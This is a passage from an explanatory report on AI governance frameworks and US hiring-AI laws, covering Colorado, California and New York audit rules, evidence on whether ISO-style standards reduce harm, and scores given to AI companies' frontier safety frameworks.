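A narrow, accurate claim is safer than a broad one. A claim to be "NIST-certified" is always false because NIST does not certify companies under the framework, and "NIST-compliant" has no clear meaning because the framework sets no pass mark. The hiring company could instead say that it used the Generative AI Profile to plan its tests, and state which version it used and which actions it left out.

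### What is the hiring agent's position?

Suppose the hiring company fills jobs in Texas, Colorado and California.

| Law | Does it apply to the hiring company? | What is following a framework worth? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Yes, for intentional discrimination | It supports one route to the defence |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No defence, but useful records |
| California's automated-decision rules | Only if the agent substantially replaces human decisions | Test results may support an exception for hiring |
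| California SB 813 | Only if the company chooses an audit | The audit may count as evidence |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No, but they may bind the model's developer | No protection |
| Title VII | Yes | No defence, but possible evidence |

Colorado will require the most new work. The act covers rankings that materially influence who gets a job, so having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't exempt the agent. The company must notify applicants before using the agent. If the agent influenced a rejection, the company must explain the agent's role and the applicant's rights in plain language within 30 days. Applicants can then ask for the agent's name and version, the developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. The inventory the company built under NIST's framework would contain most of this information.

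A rejected applicant can also request human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and authority, look at the original evidence, and not simply default to the agent's output. A recruiter could meet that standard by spending three minutes reading the CV, but not by approving a list of names. For three years, the company must keep the records it needs to prove compliance.

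A company that uses a foundation model may not get much help from the model's developer. Colorado's act requires a developer to make disclosures only if it marketed, configured or licensed its system for decisions the act covers, and a general-purpose model may not qualify. The act also voids contract clauses that would shift the cost of the company's own discrimination onto the developer (Holland & Knight, 2026), though the company can still buy insurance.

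California's new automated-decision rules also start on 1 January. They apply only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only when the technology makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a human counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The hiring company's approval step could keep its rejections outside the rules, but only if recruiters review them in this way.

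If the rules apply, the company must generally let applicants opt out or appeal to a person. It may be exempt if it uses the agent only to assess ability to do the job, and the agent works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The analyst's comparison of women and men would be important evidence, and a ratio of 0.67 would make the exemption hard to claim.

### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

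Testing creates legal risk, which is a good reason to offer a safe harbour. A company that compares selection rates may produce a damaging report that an applicant's lawyer could find. If the law gives some protection to companies that look for faults and fix them, managers have less reason to avoid testing. A named framework also gives a small company a clearer idea of what to do than a general duty of "reasonable care".

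Critics can reply that the frameworks are too flexible to justify immunity. Because companies set their own risk limits, a company with a lax limit could earn the same protection as one with a strict limit. An audit would help only if auditors had reliable methods. BSA, a software trade group, warned that SB 813 could favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. BSA was arguing against the state scheme, but its warning is an equally good argument against giving companies immunity for passing an audit.

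California's final choice makes sense for now because a court can give a thorough audit considerable weight and disregard a superficial one. Under a complete defence, both would protect the company equally. But companies get little certainty, so they have less incentive to pay for an audit.

If lawmakers want a stronger incentive, they should make protection depend on finding and repairing a particular fault, as Colorado's 2024 defence did. The company's risk policy does not help the accountant whom the hiring agent left off the longlist because of her career break. She could benefit if the company had to find the bad instruction, remove it and reconsider her application before claiming any protection from a fine. She should still be able to sue, because the job may have gone to someone else by then.

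## Is there evidence that following a framework makes AI systems safer?

Nobody appears to have published a study that answers this question for the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Such a study would compare organisations that adopted one of them with similar organisations that did not, and measure the harm their AI systems caused. The nearest evidence comes from older ISO standards and from New York City, where a law has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

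### Why a simple comparison misleads

Companies that adopt a framework may make fewer errors because of a *selection effect*. Companies that already test their software have less work to do to adopt a framework, so they are more likely to adopt one. Suppose 50 companies with hiring agents adopt the NIST framework and 50 do not. The adopters wrongly reject 10 of every 1,000 suitable applicants, and the others reject 20. The framework may have caused none of this difference, because the adopters' rate may already have been 10 before they adopted it.

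Selection can also hide a standard's benefit. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu point out that heavy polluters may seek an environmental certificate to reduce public pressure and get fewer inspections. If AI companies sought certificates after scandals, certified companies could look worse than average even if the standard helped them.

Researchers reduce the problem by matching each adopter with a similar non-adopter and comparing how both change over time. If the adopters' rate falls from 12 to 8 while the rate at matched companies falls from 12 to 10, they attribute a reduction of two to the framework, not four.

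Choosing companies at random gives even better evidence, because careful companies cannot select themselves. California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the sites it inspects this way. The inspections reduced injuries and their costs, and researchers detected no harm to companies' performance or profits, according to ISHN's *Study*, a trade-press report. A government could run a similar test of an AI framework by offering randomly chosen companies free help with adopting it.

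Adopting a framework also changes which faults a company notices. If the hiring company had kept no logs before, it might have recorded no contradictory letters, then found 40 in its first year of logging. Its safety record would look worse just as it became able to fix the fault. Researchers should therefore measure harm independently of each company's own monitoring, for example by sending the same test applications to all of them.

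Serious incidents are rare, so a study that counted them would need many companies. If 5% of companies had a serious AI incident each year and adopting a framework cut that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 adopters and as many non-adopters for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are probably too few companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, for such a study. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) covers 16 standards but not this one. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* lists 15 certification bodies, including applicants, in an American accreditation programme that began in January 2024.

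### What reports of AI failures can show

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the closest study of AI itself. It used automated keyword searches on 480 incidents selected from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, to look for signs that organisations had taken the post-deployment steps that the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and the EU's data protection law call for.

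The organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents. Of those, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the 456 incidents that journalists, users or other outsiders found. For the NIST framework, 95.8% of the internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the others.

The gap under the AI Act is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' measure of monitoring included how an incident was detected. Incidents that a company found itself were therefore likely to score better. Mumtaz and colleagues also warn that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses faults that companies fix quietly. Some of their coding is also questionable. For example, they treat Manage 3 as NIST's category on communication, although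 it covers risks from third parties such as model suppliers.

Even if every report were coded correctly, the study could not show whether frameworks prevent failures, because it includes only systems that failed. It does show that the public learns little about precautions. Only 9.4% of the reports contained evidence of continuous monitoring, while in 57.5% someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm.

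### What happened with older standards

Because ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO's older management standards, studies of those are a reasonable substitute, although their results vary.

The most useful study concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. It finds that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After matching workplaces and comparing changes over time, it estimates that certification itself reduced the number of injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

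Both the selection effect and the 20% improvement are good news for a buyer who wants a safe supplier, because the certificate indicates a workplace that was safer to begin with and then improved. Only the 20% is relevant to a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory, and even that may not hold for companies that adopt the standard unwillingly.

ISO 9001 is not mainly a safety standard, and it had a weaker effect on safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not fall.

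*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities to test the effect of ISO 14001, the environmental standard. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for differences in which facilities chose to certify. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions, so the result suggests that a voluntary standard can help without strong enforcement. Potoski and Prakash's companion study of about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations.

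Across countries, the association between ISO 14001 adoption and lower pollution is small. *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution* covers 138 countries from 1991 to 2005 and links a 1% increase in adoption to about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide. It found no statistically significant link for water pollution in the 72 countries with data. The researchers had expected a stronger result for air than for water because companies, regulators and campaigners concentrate on more visible pollution.

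Other studies found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. Nemati and colleagues list four, published between 2005 and 2015.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

A factory that investigates each injury and removes its cause should have fewer injuries, and a company that does the same with wrongful rejections should likewise have fewer of those. The benefit may be larger for complicated systems. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that certification improved safety, productivity and profitability. The gains were greater where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects others. The hiring agent fits this description well, since a badly read CV affects the ranking and then the letter.

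But a broken arm is much easier to detect than a wrongful rejection. The worker and the employer both know about the injury, whereas an applicant whom the agent misjudged gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant. The finding on air and water pollution suggests that companies may focus mostly on harms that outsiders can see. An AI company could respond quickly to a chatbot that insults customers but leave an unfair ranking in place for years.

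AI systems also change faster than most factories do. The 20% reduction in injuries is therefore a reason to expect some benefit from ISO/IEC 42001 and to fund a proper study, but not an estimate of how large that benefit would be.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, as the analyst did when she calculated a ratio of 0.67. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

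Later that year, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, counts for more than any other factor or overrules people's conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these criteria. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers therefore could not tell how many employers the law required to comply.

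The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, however, several auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue.

*Auditing the Audits*, a larger study, had less reassuring results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%.

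Many of the ratios were unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 was 28% if those applicants resembled the others, and 70% if they all belonged to whichever group was being compared. Some auditors used invented test data, and one set of scores came from a random number generator, so those audits looked complete but contained no information about how the tool treats people.

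The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers and jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between combined ratios and those for a single position. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A tool selects 60 men and 30 women for the warehouse job, and 30 men and 60 women for the office job. The ratio is 0.5 for each job, but the combined ratio is 1.0 because the tool selected 90 men and 90 women in total.

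The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

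According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It refused to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints or to research why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, but their consulting firm sells the audits the law requires and would benefit from that.

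New York therefore provides good evidence about how an audit requirement can fail, but none about whether audits reduce discrimination. The city may learn more from a study of how such tools affect employees, which the New York City Council ordered in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

### Scores for AI companies' own safety frameworks

Developers of the most advanced models write their own frameworks for catastrophic risks, and several groups have graded them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of these frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for them. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider", and two further researchers checked the scores for consistency.

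The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so other AI companies have already made many of the missing commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

These scores measure what companies have written down, not how safe their models are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or break its promises. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored 21% here, slightly more than Google DeepMind, but another group using a wider range of evidence gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

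The researchers worked at SaferAI, which also helped the technology company G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic replaced the assessed version of its policy in February 2026, so its score is out of date. More fundamentally, the researchers have to assume that a better framework means less risk, which nobody has tested for AI companies.

### What does it cost?

None of these studies measured the cost of following an AI framework. An auditor's fee would be a poor estimate because it excludes the cost of the controls. At an assumed $40 an hour, the 2,375 hours a year that the hiring company's recruiters spend checking rejections cost $95,000. If they catch 200 of the agent's 250 misjudgements, the company pays $475 for each good candidate it would otherwise have lost. That is probably much less than a bad hire would cost the company, though an applicant would put a different value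 on the interview.

Having two recruiters read 4,000 past applications takes another 400 hours, which costs $16,000. This test prevents no errors by itself, but the company needs it to identify the 250 misjudgements and calculate the $475.

Ignoring a rule can be cheaper than complying with it. *Null Compliance* puts the highest theoretical fine for one continuing violation of New York's law at $547,500 a year, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published. An employer that compared the price of an audit with the fines it could realistically expect had little financial reason to comply.

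### Is it only compliance on paper?

New York's experience supports the criticism that frameworks mainly produce documents. Mumtaz and colleagues describe a "governance theatre" in which policies multiply but nobody enforces them. Risk policies that no engineer reads are probably a more common example than an audit based on random numbers, which is an extreme case.

Defenders of frameworks answer that nobody can measure harm without records. The analyst could calculate the 0.67 ratio only because the company had logged the agent's choices and knew which applicants were women. New York's auditors often lacked such data. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the result, or the agent will keep screening applicants the same way.

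The defenders are right about this, but their argument justifies keeping records only if somebody uses them. The injury studies support this conclusion, since a safety standard can reduce injuries only if managers change something at work. A buyer can check for this by asking a supplier which test its system last failed and what changed as a result. A supplier with a complete set of policies and no failed tests has probably not tested very hard. The hiring company could answer by showing the instruction about "steady recent experience" that it deleted and the new selection rates.
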